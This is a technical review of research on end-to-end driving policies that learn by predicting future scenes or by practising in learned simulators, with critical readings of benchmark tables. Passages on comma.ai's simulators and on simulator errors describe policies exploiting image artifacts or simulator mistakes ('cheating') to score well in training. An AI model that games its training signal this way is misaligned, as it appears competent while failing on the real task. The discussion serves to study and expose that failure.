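Fang and colleagues' policy predicts poorly, although one would expect a policy that benefits from prediction to predict well. They tested the predictors on 374 moments from 15 newly recorded drives. The full method's mean squared error was 0.0302, only 3% lower than the 0.0310 from repeating its own estimate of the present scene for every future moment. Repeating the true features of the present, which the policy never receives, gave an error of about 0.016.

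The errors also hardly grow with time. For one trained copy, they were 0.0304 for the present and 0.0306 for two seconds ahead. Nearly all of the predictor's difficulty is therefore in working out the overhead view of the scene from the car's cameras, rather than how the scene will change. Training to predict the future seems to teach mostly the layout of the present, as the semantic maps did.

Separation improved the driving but made the predictions slightly worse, raising their error from 0.0299 to 0.0302. DeepSight, an earlier public model whose training recipe Fang and colleagues followed, predicts the same features with a lower error of 0.0233 but has a Driving Score of 86.23.

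Wang and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between forecast error and planning. When they trained the predictor first and froze it, its forecasts came closest to the features of the real future images, but the policy scored only 87.9 PDMS. When they trained everything together and let the planning loss update the vision network, the forecast error rose by nearly a third and the PDMS rose to 89.9. The errors aren't strictly on one scale, because each model's forecasts are compared with targets from its own vision network, but a low forecast error is still a poor guide to which policy will plan well.

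### Does the closed-loop gain come from less drift?

Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test, so less drift could have raised the Driving Score, but so could fewer mistakes of any other kind. Of the full method's 54 failed routes, 21 included a departure from the planned route, 13 a collision with a vehicle and 12 a timeout, with some routes in more than one group. Route departures, the failures most likely to involve drift, were still the most common, though a car can also leave its route by ignoring an instruction to turn. Fang and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for driving-only training, so readers can't tell whether departures became rarer.

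The full method did worse than two other models at emergency braking, where looking ahead should help. It succeeded on 65.0% of Bench2Drive's emergency-braking routes, compared with 78.3% for DeepSight and 83.1% for GeRo-Qwen2.5VL, another model that learns to predict the future. It did better than both at merging. The driving-only copy has no published braking score, so the weakness may come from the base network rather than the new losses.

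The policy is also far too slow to drive on a real road, although a simulator can be paused while the policy generates a plan. Generating a plan takes about 3.5 seconds on a current high-end graphics card, during which a car at 20 m/s would travel 70 m.

### Giving the forecast to the planner

The policies described so far discard their predictions when they drive. A planner that receives the forecast as an input could use it in each decision, but if the forecast takes the car's path into account, the problem becomes circular because the forecast and the path depend on each other.

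*DriveFuture* (Hong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by starting from a rough guess of the car's path. Its planner is a diffusion model, so the planned path is mostly noise in the early steps. During those steps, the predictor uses a path in which the car keeps its present acceleration. It gradually switches to the planner's path as that path becomes less noisy.

Training has a similar handover. At first the planner receives features selected from the true future image, which gives it a reason to use this input. The training software then blends in the predicted features:

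planner's input = α · (features from the true future) + (1 − α) · (predicted features)

with α falling from nearly 1 to nearly 0. By the end, the planner relies on predictions, as it must on the road.

Hong and colleagues tested the parts on navhard, the two-stage NAVSIM v2 set. The last three columns are subscores, and higher is better throughout:

| Training | EPDMS | Drivable area | Time to collision | Lane keeping |
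|---|---|---|---|---|
| No future images | 30.9 | 72.6 | 79.7 | 46.4 |
| Prediction trained to match the true features directly | 32.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 49.5 |
| Planner conditioned on the future, no guessed paths | 32.0 | 75.2 | 78.1 | 47.6 |
| Planner conditioned on the future, with guessed paths | 34.6 | 78.8 | 79.6 | 47.6 |

These results are more relevant to drift than other NAVSIM scores, because the second stage starts the car at displaced positions. The gain of 3.7 points is close to the 4.4 that Feng and colleagues got on the same set by adding perturbed recovery examples, but the two policies differ in too many ways for us to rank the methods. Most of the 3.7-point gain comes from staying in the drivable area. The time-to-collision score didn't improve, so the forecast apparently helped the policy follow the road but not keep its distance from other cars.

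However, the gain is smaller than the effect of tuning. Hong and colleagues varied three settings of the full method: how far ahead it predicts, how many feature vectors the forecast contains, and when in training the true future fades out. A poor choice of any one lowered the score from 34.6 to between 28.2 and 30.2, below the score of the policy that had seen no future images. They compared these settings on the test scenes, so the best settings may have scored highest partly because they suit those scenes.

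Each condition has only one score, from a single training run. Two of the four rows also have identical values for lane keeping and both comfort measures, which is very unlikely for separately trained policies and may be a copying error. The published leaderboard score of 55.5 is weak evidence about forecasting because it uses a separate program that picks the best of 100 candidate paths. The tests of the individual parts leave that program out.

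Wang and colleagues also feed the forecast to a diffusion planner, and they separate the benefit of training a predictor from the benefit of using its output. These are single runs on NAVSIM v1:

| Policy | PDMS |
|---|---|
| No prediction | 88.9 |
| Prediction as an extra loss only | 89.0 |
| Predicted image features also given to the planner | 89.4 |
| Predicted speed and acceleration also given, but not the image features | 89.3 |
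| Both given | 89.6 |

Most of the improvement appears only when the planner receives the forecast. However, a change that involves no prediction did nearly as well. Wang and colleagues built a module that steers the planner's attention towards the part of the image along each candidate path, and this module alone raised the score from 88.9 to 89.5. Adding the whole forecasting system to it raised the score by another 0.4.

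### What the planner takes from the forecast

A planner might improve because it has an extra input while paying little attention to what that input contains. Wang and colleagues tested this by taking a trained policy and changing only the future features it received while planning. They used a version without the attention module or the predicted speeds, so that the image features were the only source of information about the future:

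| Future features given to the planner | PDMS | Drivable area | Progress | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 89.4 | 97.1 | 83.6 | 95.4 |
| Predicted, with the four moments shuffled | 89.4 | 97.1 | 83.6 | 95.4 |
| From the true future images | 89.6 | 97.0 | 83.5 | 96.0 |
| Predicted, with three-quarters removed | 89.0 | 96.7 | 82.7 | 95.7 |
| None (all zeros) | 88.0 | 95.8 | 81.2 | 95.9 |
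| The present, repeated | 87.0 | 95.6 | 81.7 | 93.7 |
| Predicted for a different scene | 87.0 | 95.9 | 81.7 | 93.2 |

The planner clearly responds to the content of the predicted features. Replacing them with features from another scene lowers the score by 2.4 points, more than removing them does. Replacing them with features from the present image lowers it by the same amount. This second drop can't be caused by the difference between real image features and the smoother predicted ones the planner was trained on, because real features from the true future don't lower the score.

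Removing all future features lowers the score by 1.4 points, but the forecast adds only half a point. A policy trained without these features scores 88.9, so about 0.9 of the loss comes from removing an input that the planner had learned to rely on.

Shuffling the order of the four forecasts is the most informative test. It changed none of the subscores, although a driver who expects a pedestrian to step out needs to know whether that will happen in one second or in four. The planner seems to use the forecasts as one general description of what lies ahead. This description could help it choose a route through a junction, but it is too vague for judging whether two cars will reach the same spot at the same time.

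Perfect forecasts added only 0.2 points, so improving the predictor would help this planner very little. The planner had trained with imperfect forecasts, however, and a planner trained with accurate forecasts from the start might make better use of them.

The subscores show that without its predicted future, the car made less progress and left the drivable area more often, but kept its time-to-collision margin in slightly more scenes (95.9% compared with 95.4%). The forecast therefore made the policy drive more boldly. With a forecast from the wrong scene, the car kept that margin in only 93.2% of scenes, which is about 330 more violations than with no forecast in a test of 12,147 scenes. A bad forecast is therefore a hazard in itself, and one would expect forecasts to be bad when the car has drifted off course.

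Another test suggests that the predicted features contain information other than a forecast of future images. Wang and colleagues froze the network and trained a small separate one to estimate the expert's path from different sets of features. The average error was 2.31 with features of the present image, 2.10 with features of the true future images, and 1.55 with the predicted features. A forecast can't describe the future better than the true future images do, so something else in the predicted features must help in finding the path. The predictor also receives the car's speed, acceleration and turn command, and may be passing these on.

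Robot researchers have asked whether a policy needs to predict the future at run time. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy that learns from future video but can choose its actions without generating any. If such a policy does as well as one that generates the video first, the benefit of prediction must come from training. The question isn't settled for robots, because a later design, Faster-WAM, again uses a few predicted features at run time, as Fang and colleagues note.

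For driving, the comparison by Wang and colleagues comes closest to showing whether prediction at run time adds anything to prediction in training. A policy that predicted only in training scored 89.0, and one that also predicted at run time scored 89.6. Forecasting takes about 26 ms of the 58 ms the full policy needs for each plan. Fang and colleagues got a much larger gain without forecasting at run time, but they used a different benchmark and didn't test a version that forecasts at run time.

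### How far this supports the argument

The first premise, that path labels give the policy too little information about the scene, has the best support. Adding visual targets improved the policy in every run by Fan and colleagues, and DriveVLA-W0's results are consistent with this. But using a map of the current scene as the target worked at least as well as using a future image.

Much less evidence supports the second premise, that predicting the next images forces a network to learn where the car is and how it is moving. One policy improved even though its forecasts were barely better than assuming nothing would change, and another made no use of the order of the moments it had predicted. If prediction taught motion as the premise requires, accurate forecasts and good plans should go together more often than they do.

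The remaining premises concern a car that is off course, but most of these experiments never test a policy in that situation. NAVSIM v1 is an open-loop test that starts from positions a human driver reached, so a higher score on it cannot show that a policy drifts less. Wang and colleagues name interactive closed-loop testing as the next step for their method.

The remaining evidence is DriveFuture's gain on displaced starts and the closed-loop gain on Bench2Drive. Better recovery could explain both gains, but neither experiment tested whether a car recovered from a known error. Results from one simulator are also not conclusive, because WA-JEPA, which also learned by predicting future features, passed most junction turns in HUGSIM but very few in AlpaSim.

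The missing experiment is to start the driving-only copy and the full method off their intended path and count how often each returns to it. This would not be hard to run, because Fang and colleagues have released their code and models, and the simulator can start a car off its path.

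## Practising inside a learned driving simulator

Training inside the predictor is the only use of prediction described earlier that changes which states the policy trains on. Each practice drive starts from a recorded moment, and after a few predicted steps the policy's own steering has determined where the simulated car is.

Practising in a learned simulator can reduce drift only if the simulator's predictions match what the car would encounter on the road and the policy gets a training signal for how to recover. The systems differ mostly in where that signal comes from.

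### Drawing predicted states towards the human's

Popov, Degirmenci and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a system from NVIDIA that practises on compact internal states instead of images. Each *latent state* is a list of 512 numbers that summarises the scene. At every step:

1. A vision network turns two successive front-camera frames, the route and the speed into a description of the present scene.
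2. A *state estimator* combines this description with a memory of earlier states and the expert's last action. It outputs a bell-shaped distribution over latent states, and the software draws one at random.
3. The world model outputs a distribution for the same moment without using the new image. It has only the memory and the policy's own last action.
4. The policy turns a latent state into steering and acceleration.

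Training uses clips of 12 frames, or 1.2 seconds. At each step, the software randomly carries forward either the estimator's state or the world model's. When it picks the world model's, the policy has to act from a state that resulted from its own earlier action, with some random variation added. That state may be one that no human driver in the recordings ever reached.

The loss is

loss = errors in the rebuilt image, overhead map and action + KL( q ‖ p )

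where q is the distribution estimated from the recorded image and p is the world model's. The KL divergence measures how far apart they are. If both have the same spread σ, it is the sum, over all 512 numbers, of (difference in means)² / (2σ²). An action that leads away from the human's next state should increase this term, and training then adjusts the policy's earlier actions to reduce it. The policy therefore gets a correction even though nobody has labelled the off-course state.

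This method works only if the world model responds realistically to wrong actions, which is hard to learn from expert recordings. The loss does little to help, because it compares the predicted state with the one the human reached, whatever the policy does. A world model that ignored the action and always predicted the human's next state would do well on this loss, but the policy would learn nothing from it about how to return to the human's path. The method also lets a later error change an earlier action, which Yadav and colleagues deliberately prevented in their own method.

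The practice drives also last only 1.2 seconds. In that time, the 0.2° steering bias moves the example car just 0.37 m off its line, though the random draws can add to that.

### What the comparison with cloning isolates

Popov and colleagues compared their policy with a cloned one in Town02, one of CARLA's towns:

| Measure | World model and random sampling | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Routes completed without a crash | 80% | 30% |
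| Distance completed | 0.9 km | 0.8 km |
| Driving Score | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Reward | 3,500 | 2,937 |

The difference in crashes is large, but it may be based on few drives. Both percentages are multiples of ten, as they would be with ten drives per policy. With only ten each, a gap of eight to three would arise by chance about one time in 14.

The cloned policy had the same networks at run time, including the memory. But it was trained without the world model and its KL term, and with the estimator's average in place of randomly sampled states, so the table can't separate the effects of these two differences. In a footnote, Popov and colleagues report that adding sampling to cloning helped slightly but the car still drifted and collided, though they give no figures. They also report there that ten times as much data did not solve the problem.

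Sampling alone probably helps little, because a randomly drawn state here keeps the expert's original action as its label, whereas ALVINN paired its shifted images with a corrected steering direction. Only the KL term can train the policy to return to the expert's path.

An earlier system built on the same principle gives a cleaner comparison. MILE, which Hu, Corrado and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving*, also learns a policy and a latent world model together from an expert's recordings. It trained on 32 hours of driving in CARLA, and its Driving Score of 61.1 in a new town and new weather beat the previous best of 46.5. Hu and colleagues also trained a version without the KL term that matches predicted to estimated states. These are averages over three runs, and higher is better throughout:

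| Training | Driving Score | Route completed (%) | Infraction score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MILE | 61.1 ± 3.2 | 97.4 ± 0.8 | 63.0 ± 3.0 | 7,621 ± 460 |
| Without matching | 63.3 ± 2.2 | 91.5 ± 5.0 | 68.7 ± 1.8 | 6,084 ± 1,429 |

Matching did not improve the Driving Score, but it raised the reward, which penalises the car at every moment for straying from the lane centre, driving at the wrong speed or committing an infraction. Less drift would raise the reward, but the reward also depends on speed, and it varied a lot between runs that did not use matching.

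Popov and colleagues report a Driving Score of 70.0 in the town where MILE was tested. Their system also has a newer vision network, so the gain over MILE is weak evidence that practising on predicted states helps. The reported figures aren't quite consistent, because the car completed 100% of its routes with an average infraction score of 80, which should give a Driving Score of 80.

Popov and colleagues also ran a test more relevant to drift, in which they pushed the car off course. They overrode the policy with a 30° steering command for 0.3 seconds at a time, then gave control back. On the route they show, the cloned policy hit a guardrail after the second push, while the full system recovered from every push and finished. If the 30° refers to the front wheels, one push at 5 m/s would turn the example car by about 18°, far more than the 4° that spoiled junction turns in Gao and colleagues'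 tests. The experiments on prediction losses lacked this kind of test. However, Popov and colleagues give examples instead of counts.

They also trained the system on 450 hours of real driving and ran it in DRIVE Sim, a more realistic NVIDIA simulator, with a control delay of about a quarter of a second. They report that it recovered well, but again give no figures.

### Practising on generated video

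comma.ai, the company that develops openpilot, gives its policies an explicit label for every off-course state. Its older simulators used *re-projection*. Software estimates how far away each point in a recorded frame is, then redraws the frame from the simulated car's new position.

Re-projection puts the car exactly where the policy steered it, but as Goff and colleagues explain, the method assumes a static scene, so other drivers don't react to the car. Errors in distance, gaps behind objects and reflections at night also leave visible artifacts in the redrawn image. To limit these artifacts, comma.ai typically kept the simulated car within 4 m of its recorded position.

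Some of the marks also depend on how far the car has moved from the recorded path, so a policy can use them to judge how far to steer back. comma.ai calls this cheating. Such a policy recovers well in training but gets no cue to return on the road, where the camera image has no marks however far the car has drifted. The leaning poles in NVIDIA's altered images from 2016 offered a similar shortcut.

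In the newer method, a learned predictor generates the images. It receives recorded video up to the present, along with some frames from later in the same drive (the future anchoring described earlier). The policy acts, and the predictor generates the next frame from the car's new position. The predictor's second output, trained on human paths, then gives a path from that position to the place where the later frames were recorded. That path is the policy's training label, and the cycle repeats from the new frame. Without the later frames, the predicted path did not lead back.

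Anchoring also gives the teacher information that the policy lacks. Goff and colleagues show a generated drive in which the traffic light turns green because it is green in the later frames. If the labelled path has the car moving off before the light changes, the policy is trained to copy a decision that can't be predicted from its own images, much as in the example of the pedestrian hidden behind a van.

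comma.ai introduced the method to its product in stages. *openpilot 0.10* (2025) took its training labels from the world model but still used re-projected video. With *openpilot 0.11* (2026), both the video and the labels come from the world model. That model has 2 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 million minutes of driving, or about 42,000 hours. One graphics processor generates 12.2 frames a second, and the policy uses five, so an hour of computing yields nearly two and a half hours of practice. The training software also disturbs the policy with steering errors, control delays and other noise, a precaution that *openpilot 0.10.3* expanded.

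In a learned simulator, moving the car as commanded matters as much as producing realistic images. When Goff and colleagues commanded a shift of half a metre, their predictor moved the car less than that. The release notes for 0.11 show a commanded shift of 1 m in both simulators, and comma.ai presents the generated one as accurate, but it provides sample videos rather than measured errors.

The clearest benefit comma.ai describes is better speed control. Re-projection could simulate only small changes in the car's progress along the road, so earlier policies got little practice at adjusting their speed and did not reliably drive at a reasonable speed on highways. In simulated tests on an empty highway, the new policy settled at a suitable speed much more readily.

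As evidence from real roads, comma.ai reports that users of its test version now choose the mode in which the network controls the car's speed more often than the older cruise control. This suggests that they like how the car drives, but it doesn't measure how often the car drifts or the driver takes over, and these users had chosen to use an early version.

Waymo also uses a learned simulator. In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model built on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general-purpose generator of interactive scenes. It produces camera images and lidar data, and engineers can change the car's route, the other road users or the weather. According to Waymo, the model stays realistic when the simulated route departs far from the recorded one, whereas 3D reconstructions break down visually. That would be an advantage for practising recovery, but the announcement supports the claim with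 sample videos and gives no benchmark results. It also focuses on rare events, such as tornadoes and an elephant in the road, rather than small steering errors.

### When the policy learns the simulator's mistakes

A policy that trains in a simulator adapts to both the road and the simulator's errors. A learned predictor can get the car's motion wrong as well as its appearance. One likely error, as with the passive predictor described earlier, is predicting that a drifting car will move back towards its lane.

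If the generated video halved the car's offset from its line every second, whatever the policy did, practice in the simulator would not reveal some steering faults. For example, the policy in the steering table that reacts to heading but not to offset, with the usual 0.2° bias, would settle 0.31 m from the line, about as close as a policy with correct feedback gets on a real road. On a real road, it would be 1.2 m off after six seconds and move another 0.2 m away every second. A policy that learned only from the results of its actions in the simulator would get little training signal to correct this fault.

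comma.ai argues that a policy won't cheat as long as it is smaller than the simulator. Size seems to be the wrong criterion for an error like this one. The policy doesn't have to model the simulator in order to benefit from the mistake, since it only has to leave out a response. Explicit labels offer better protection, because the policy then has to match the path back regardless of what the simulated car does next. However, comma.ai's labels come from the same network as its images, so the two may share errors.

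Errors also compound in the predictors, which learn from real frames but then have to continue from frames they generated. comma.ai varies the noise information its predictor receives in training to make it more robust to these errors. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) instead guards against them by starting short practice drives from real states and mixing them with real experience. It did better than three standard reinforcement-learning methods, but only in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator that also supplied the "real" experience.

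Prediction can be good enough to drive on for short stretches. Hu and colleagues report that MILE maintained its performance when it drove on predicted states alone for up to 30% of the time. However, camera images corrected any errors between those stretches, which would not happen during a long practice drive inside a predictor.

A simulator's errors matter most when the policy does something dangerous. The driving model Vista generated a collision in only 9 of 100 real crash scenes, so a policy practising in it would rarely receive a penalty for crashing. Reinforcement learning in such a simulator could make the policy more reckless, because risky driving would seem safe.

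### Teaching the simulator about bad driving

To correct this, Yang, Chitta and colleagues added the CARLA clips to ReSim's training data. They also trained a version without the clips to measure their effect.

ReSim reports two tests. The first used 540 clips from a dataset that ReSim had not trained on. Each model received the path the human drove, and its error was how far the car in the generated video strayed from that path. Even real video has an error of 0.58, presumably because estimating a path from images is imprecise.

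The second test used 300 difficult NAVSIM scenes in which one of two planners fails and the other succeeds. The model generated a video for each planner's path, a separate network trained on CARLA's infraction scores rated the videos, and the car took the path with the higher rating:

| Model | Deviation from the given path (lower is better) | PDMS after choosing a planner |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 1.89 | 59.2 |
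| ReSim without CARLA clips | 1.18 | 69.7 |
| ReSim | 0.86 | 74.1 |

Using the same planner every time scores about 47, compared with 94.2 for a perfect choice. The CARLA clips therefore help, but ReSim still achieves little more than half of the possible gain. The 4.4-point difference between its two versions corresponds to about 14 of the 300 scenes.

The first test covers only ordinary human paths, where a simulator is least likely to go wrong. For dangerous paths, Yang, Chitta and colleagues asked people to compare the videos. ReSim received the most votes for both realism and following the path, but votes are a weak test of whether the car ends up in the right place. A video can look convincing even if the car's position is off by half a metre, which is enough to matter for recovery.

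ReSim's predicted video can also serve as a plan. A separate network turned it into a path and scored 86.6 PDMS, while a network of the same design given only past video scored 78.4. With the true future video, the score was 90.8, so better prediction could add about four points at most. Like other NAVSIM v1 tests, these start from positions the human driver reached.

Yang, Chitta and colleagues let a simple planner drive through video generated by ReSim, four seconds at a time, and the planner reached states that no recording contained. They did not train a policy inside ReSim. They describe how to do so as an open question and note that generating the video is still slow.

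### Reinforcement learning on predicted states

In *DreamerAD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also first had to make their simulator faster. They started with Epona, a network that plans paths and generates driving video. Epona needs 100 denoising steps, which take about two seconds, to generate each frame. They trained it to produce the same result with one large step as with two steps of half the size, and repeated this until it could generate a frame in a single step, which took 0.03 seconds.

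DreamerAD practises from recorded moments. The policy plans a four-second path, and the software picks a group of similar paths from a prepared list. For each path, the world model predicts latent features every half second, and a *reward model* scores them for collisions, drivable area, progress and five other qualities. NAVSIM's scoring program supplied the scores that the reward model learned from. Training then makes paths more likely if they have a positive advantage:

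advantage = (reward of the path − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Two further terms keep the policy close to the human's path and to its own earlier behaviour. These are the results on NAVSIM v2's extended score:

| Training | EPDMS |
|---|---|
| Epona, before reinforcement learning | 85.1 |
| Full DreamerAD | 87.7 |
| Without the training for single-step prediction | 86.4 |
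| Without rewards for each half second | 87.0 |
| Candidate paths from an earlier method, WorldRFT | 86.6 |
| Candidate paths from another method, Flow-GRPO | 87.0 |

The list of paths contains only those that end within 10 m of the human's endpoint along the road, 5 m across it and 20° in heading, because the world model's predictions become unreliable further away. The two alternative methods produced jagged paths that no car would drive, and Yang, Zheng and colleagues attribute the methods' lower scores to the prediction errors these paths cause. Practice in a learned simulator seems to work best in situations similar to the simulator's training data, which is a serious limitation for a drifting car.

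Prediction quality mattered less than one would expect. Sixteen denoising steps gave the same score as one. Without the special training, single-step predictions were badly blurred, yet the policy still made half the full gain. The reward model also receives the candidate path and features of the recent past, so it may score many paths using the layout of the present scene rather than the predictions. Swapping the predicted features between candidate paths would test this, as would training the policy directly on the scoring program's results.

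DreamerAD also differs from the other systems in that its policy always plans from recorded frames, and only the reward model uses the predicted states. The policy can learn that a path would leave the road, but it never has to plan a way back from where that path ends. Its EPDMS score is in the eighties, which is typical of the one-stage test set. That test set has no displaced starts either, so the gain of 2.6 points is evidence of better plans from the human driver's positions, not of less drift.

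## Near misses, and whether anticipation reduces them

Collisions are rare in most driving tests, so researchers also look for *near misses*, in which the car avoids hitting something or leaving the road by a small margin of time or distance. If predicting future images teaches a policy to anticipate trouble, near misses should become rarer.

Drift causes some kinds of near miss much more often than others. A *conflict* involves another road user, such as a pedestrian who steps out, and can happen even when the car is exactly on its line. A *near departure* involves only the edge of the lane or the road. A policy that fails to correct small steering errors will have many near departures, but its drift will cause a conflict only if another road user is in the way.

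### Time to collision

The usual measure of a conflict is

time to collision = gap / closing speed

A car travelling at 10 m/s towards a stationary vehicle 15 m ahead will reach it in 1.5 seconds if it doesn't brake. To stop 1 m short, it must brake at 3.6 m/s² if it starts at once, 5.6 m/s² if it waits half a second, and 12.5 m/s² if it waits a full second. The last figure is well above the 8 m/s² that *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) uses as the limit for a passenger car on a dry road.

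Time to collision doesn't measure how close a car is to leaving its lane. Suppose the example car with the 0.2° steering bias follows another car at the same speed. The gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite, but one second into the drift the example car is only 0.8 seconds from crossing its lane marking.

*NAVSIM* scores time to collision as a pass or a fail for each scene. A plan fails if the time to collision falls too low at any point, which lowers an otherwise perfect score from 100 to 58. The drivable-area check penalises a car only if it leaves the area, so in NAVSIM v1 a car that stays just inside the kerb loses no points.

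The recorded scenes also limit what this score can show about anticipation. Nobody in a replayed scene reacts to the policy's car, and because the policy makes a single plan, it can't notice a hazard late and correct itself. The human drivers have a perfect time-to-collision score, which means a person got through every scene without a near miss by this measure, so scenes in which only foresight would have helped are probably scarce.

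### An experiment with predicted frames

In *From Forecasting to Planning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested how the number of predicted frames affects these scores. Their Policy World Model first learns to continue 1,747 hours of online driving video, without information about the car's actions. It then learns to drive from a front camera. At each decision, it writes a short description of the scene, generates future frames in compressed form, and plans a path using both.

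They trained versions that predict 0, 5, 10 or 15 frames. On NAVSIM, ten frames cover one second. The nuScenes column gives the percentage of plans that overlap another road user's recorded position, so lower is better. In the other columns, all from NAVSIM v1, higher is better:

| Frames predicted | nuScenes collisions (%) | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
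|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 98.0 | 95.1 | 94.1 | 82.4 | 87.3 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 81.5 | 87.7 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 98.6 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 81.8 | 88.1 |
| 15 | 0.09 | 98.7 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.4 | 88.0 |

On nuScenes, predicting ten frames nearly halves the collision rate, but the validation set has only about 6,000 frames, so the difference is around four frames. The NAVSIM result is better supported. With about 12,000 test scenes, a gain of 1.3 points in time to collision means roughly 160 fewer failures. The gain of 0.8 PDMS is also several times the spread that Fan and colleagues found between repeated runs of their own policy, though Zhao and colleagues' table has only one score per setting.

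The policy that predicted no frames had still learned from the same video, and that early training reduced collisions much more than the later prediction did. Without the early training, the nuScenes collision rate was 0.90% for the policy that predicted no frames and 1.26% for the one that predicted ten, so prediction made the driving worse when the network was bad at predicting. With early training on half the video, the rates were 0.21% and 0.14%. Learning to continue video is itself a form of future prediction, so the benefit of early training is the paper's most favourable evidence for prediction, but the paper has no control trained on the same videos with a different task, such as rebuilding the present frame.

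Prediction also takes time that these benchmarks don't count. Predicting ten frames raised the planning time on NAVSIM from 0.57 to 0.85 seconds on the team's graphics card. If the car 15 m from the stationary vehicle continues at 10 m/s while it plans, it has to brake at 6.0 m/s² to stop 1 m short after planning for 0.57 seconds, but at 9.1 m/s² after planning for 0.85 seconds, which an ordinary car can't do.

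### Foresight or caution

The policy that predicted frames also made less progress. Zhao and colleagues infer that forecasting can lead to a more conservative strategy. Any policy can avoid some conflicts by driving more slowly, so the gain may have nothing to do with anticipation.

*ReactBench-AD* happens to include a useful comparison. Theodoridis and colleagues gave an existing policy, ReCogDrive, a short course of extra training in braking for obstacles, with no image prediction. These are the changes in the ordinary NAVSIM scores in the two experiments:

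| Change to the policy | No at-fault collision | Drivable area | Time to collision | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten predicted frames | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| Braking examples | +0.6 | +0.1 | +0.7 | −1.3 | −0.2 |

Braking examples alone produced the same collision gain, so a better collision score does not prove foresight. But they reduced progress by twice as much and barely improved the drivable-area score. Better paths seem a more likely explanation for the Policy World Model's drivable-area gain than earlier braking, although a slower car also drifts less toward the outside of a bend. The two policies differ in many other ways, so the table is only suggestive evidence for this explanation.

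Driving slightly slower everywhere would hardly explain the Policy World Model's time-to-collision gain of 160 scenes. The lost progress corresponds to a uniform speed reduction of about 0.7%, which would raise a time to collision of 1.5 seconds only to 1.51. But the policy would lose the same progress if it drove half as far in about 180 scenes and changed nothing elsewhere. If those were largely the scenes in which it used to come too close to somebody, selective braking could account for the whole gain. Braking in the right scenes is much of what one would want from anticipation.

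A fair test would therefore match the two policies' progress, in one of two ways. One is to slow the policy that predicts no frames along its own paths until its progress also falls to 81.8. If its time-to-collision score then rises to 95.4, slower driving alone explains the difference. The other is to record how much the predicting policy slows down in each scene and apply the same set of slowdowns to the other policy in randomly chosen scenes. If the predicting policy still does better, it is slowing down at the right moments. Each test would need several training runs because the differences are small.

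The trade-off between safety and progress can be much larger in closed loop. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes software that checks a trained policy's paths against the detected positions of other road users before the car follows them. In its simplest form, the software switches to a cautious manoeuvre when no path passes. On Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with unusual obstacles, this check cut collisions almost fivefold, from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the share of successful routes also fell, from 63.4% to 60.0%. Counting collisions alone would therefore overstate the improvement.

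Nor does forecasting always make a policy cautious, since ForeDrive's planner drove more boldly with its forecasts than without them.

### Putting a hazard in the way

Ordinary recordings contain few emergencies, so some researchers add them. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh et al., 2024) rebuilt real streets in 3D, placed a dangerous road user in them, and let planners drive in closed loop. It scored planners on whether the car crashed and, if so, at what speed. Planners that had done well on ordinary recorded scenes showed critical flaws. Newer planners have similar trouble.

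Theodoridis and colleagues edited real camera images to put a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car on the path the human driver had taken. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed. Each policy planned once with the object visible and once without it, and the team checked both plans against the object. The difference between the two results shows how much the policy gained from seeing the hazard.

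Two of the six policies came from video-generation models, so they offer a rough check on whether learning to predict video helps. DriveWAM plans with the help of partly generated video, while SimWAM predicts video only as an extra task in training. The table gives the increase in safe plans, in percentage points, for an object that the car would reach in two seconds:

| Policy | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
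|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM (video) | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM (video) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The video models hardly reacted to the crossing pedestrian, where anticipation should matter most. However, they and ReCogDrive received only a single image, which doesn't show how fast a pedestrian is moving, while the Alpamayo models received current and earlier images from several cameras. The models also differ in size and training data, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of prediction. It does show that learning from future video doesn't guarantee a useful reaction.

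The policies seem to fail less at recognising the hazard than at acting on it. The Alpamayo models also write out their reasoning before they plan. In tests on NVIDIA's own recordings, they usually wrote that the car should slow down or stop for the pedestrian, but in most cases they then planned a path that didn't brake hard enough. Extra training of ReCogDrive also suggests that acting on the hazard is the main problem. For this training, Theodoridis and colleagues made new labels by keeping the human's path and calculating the steady braking needed to stop 1 m before the object. They also included objects beside the path, so that the policy wouldn't learn to brake at any sign of editing. After 276 training steps, with the part that interprets the images frozen, the gain from seeing the hazard rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, averaged over all objects and distances. In 308 unedited scenes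 with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead, where only the speed reading was false, safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%.

These labels serve the same purpose for emergency braking as recovery examples do for a car that has drifted. In both cases, the network had much of the information it needed but had rarely seen the right action to take. The labels supplied that action, which image prediction did not. The tests are open-loop, though, so they can't show whether a policy that reacts too weakly at first would brake harder in its next plan.

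NavSafe-∞, which Bao and colleagues introduced in 2026, tests this in closed loop. Its 280 scenarios are built around dangerous events from real driving logs and use realistic images. *AutoAgent0* gives results for eight learned policies driving without its safety software, averaged over three runs. The best, DrivoR, succeeded in 50.7% of scenarios, and the worst, DiffusionDrive, in 21.0%. *Early Readability of Trajectory Quality in Diffusion Driving Planners* (2026) adds a ninth, an early version of ReCogDrive, at 29.4%. The ranking differs from the one on NAVSIM. DiffusionDrive scores 88.1 PDMS there and an older policy, LTF, scores 83.8, but LTF succeeded more often on NavSafe-∞, in 27.7% of scenarios.

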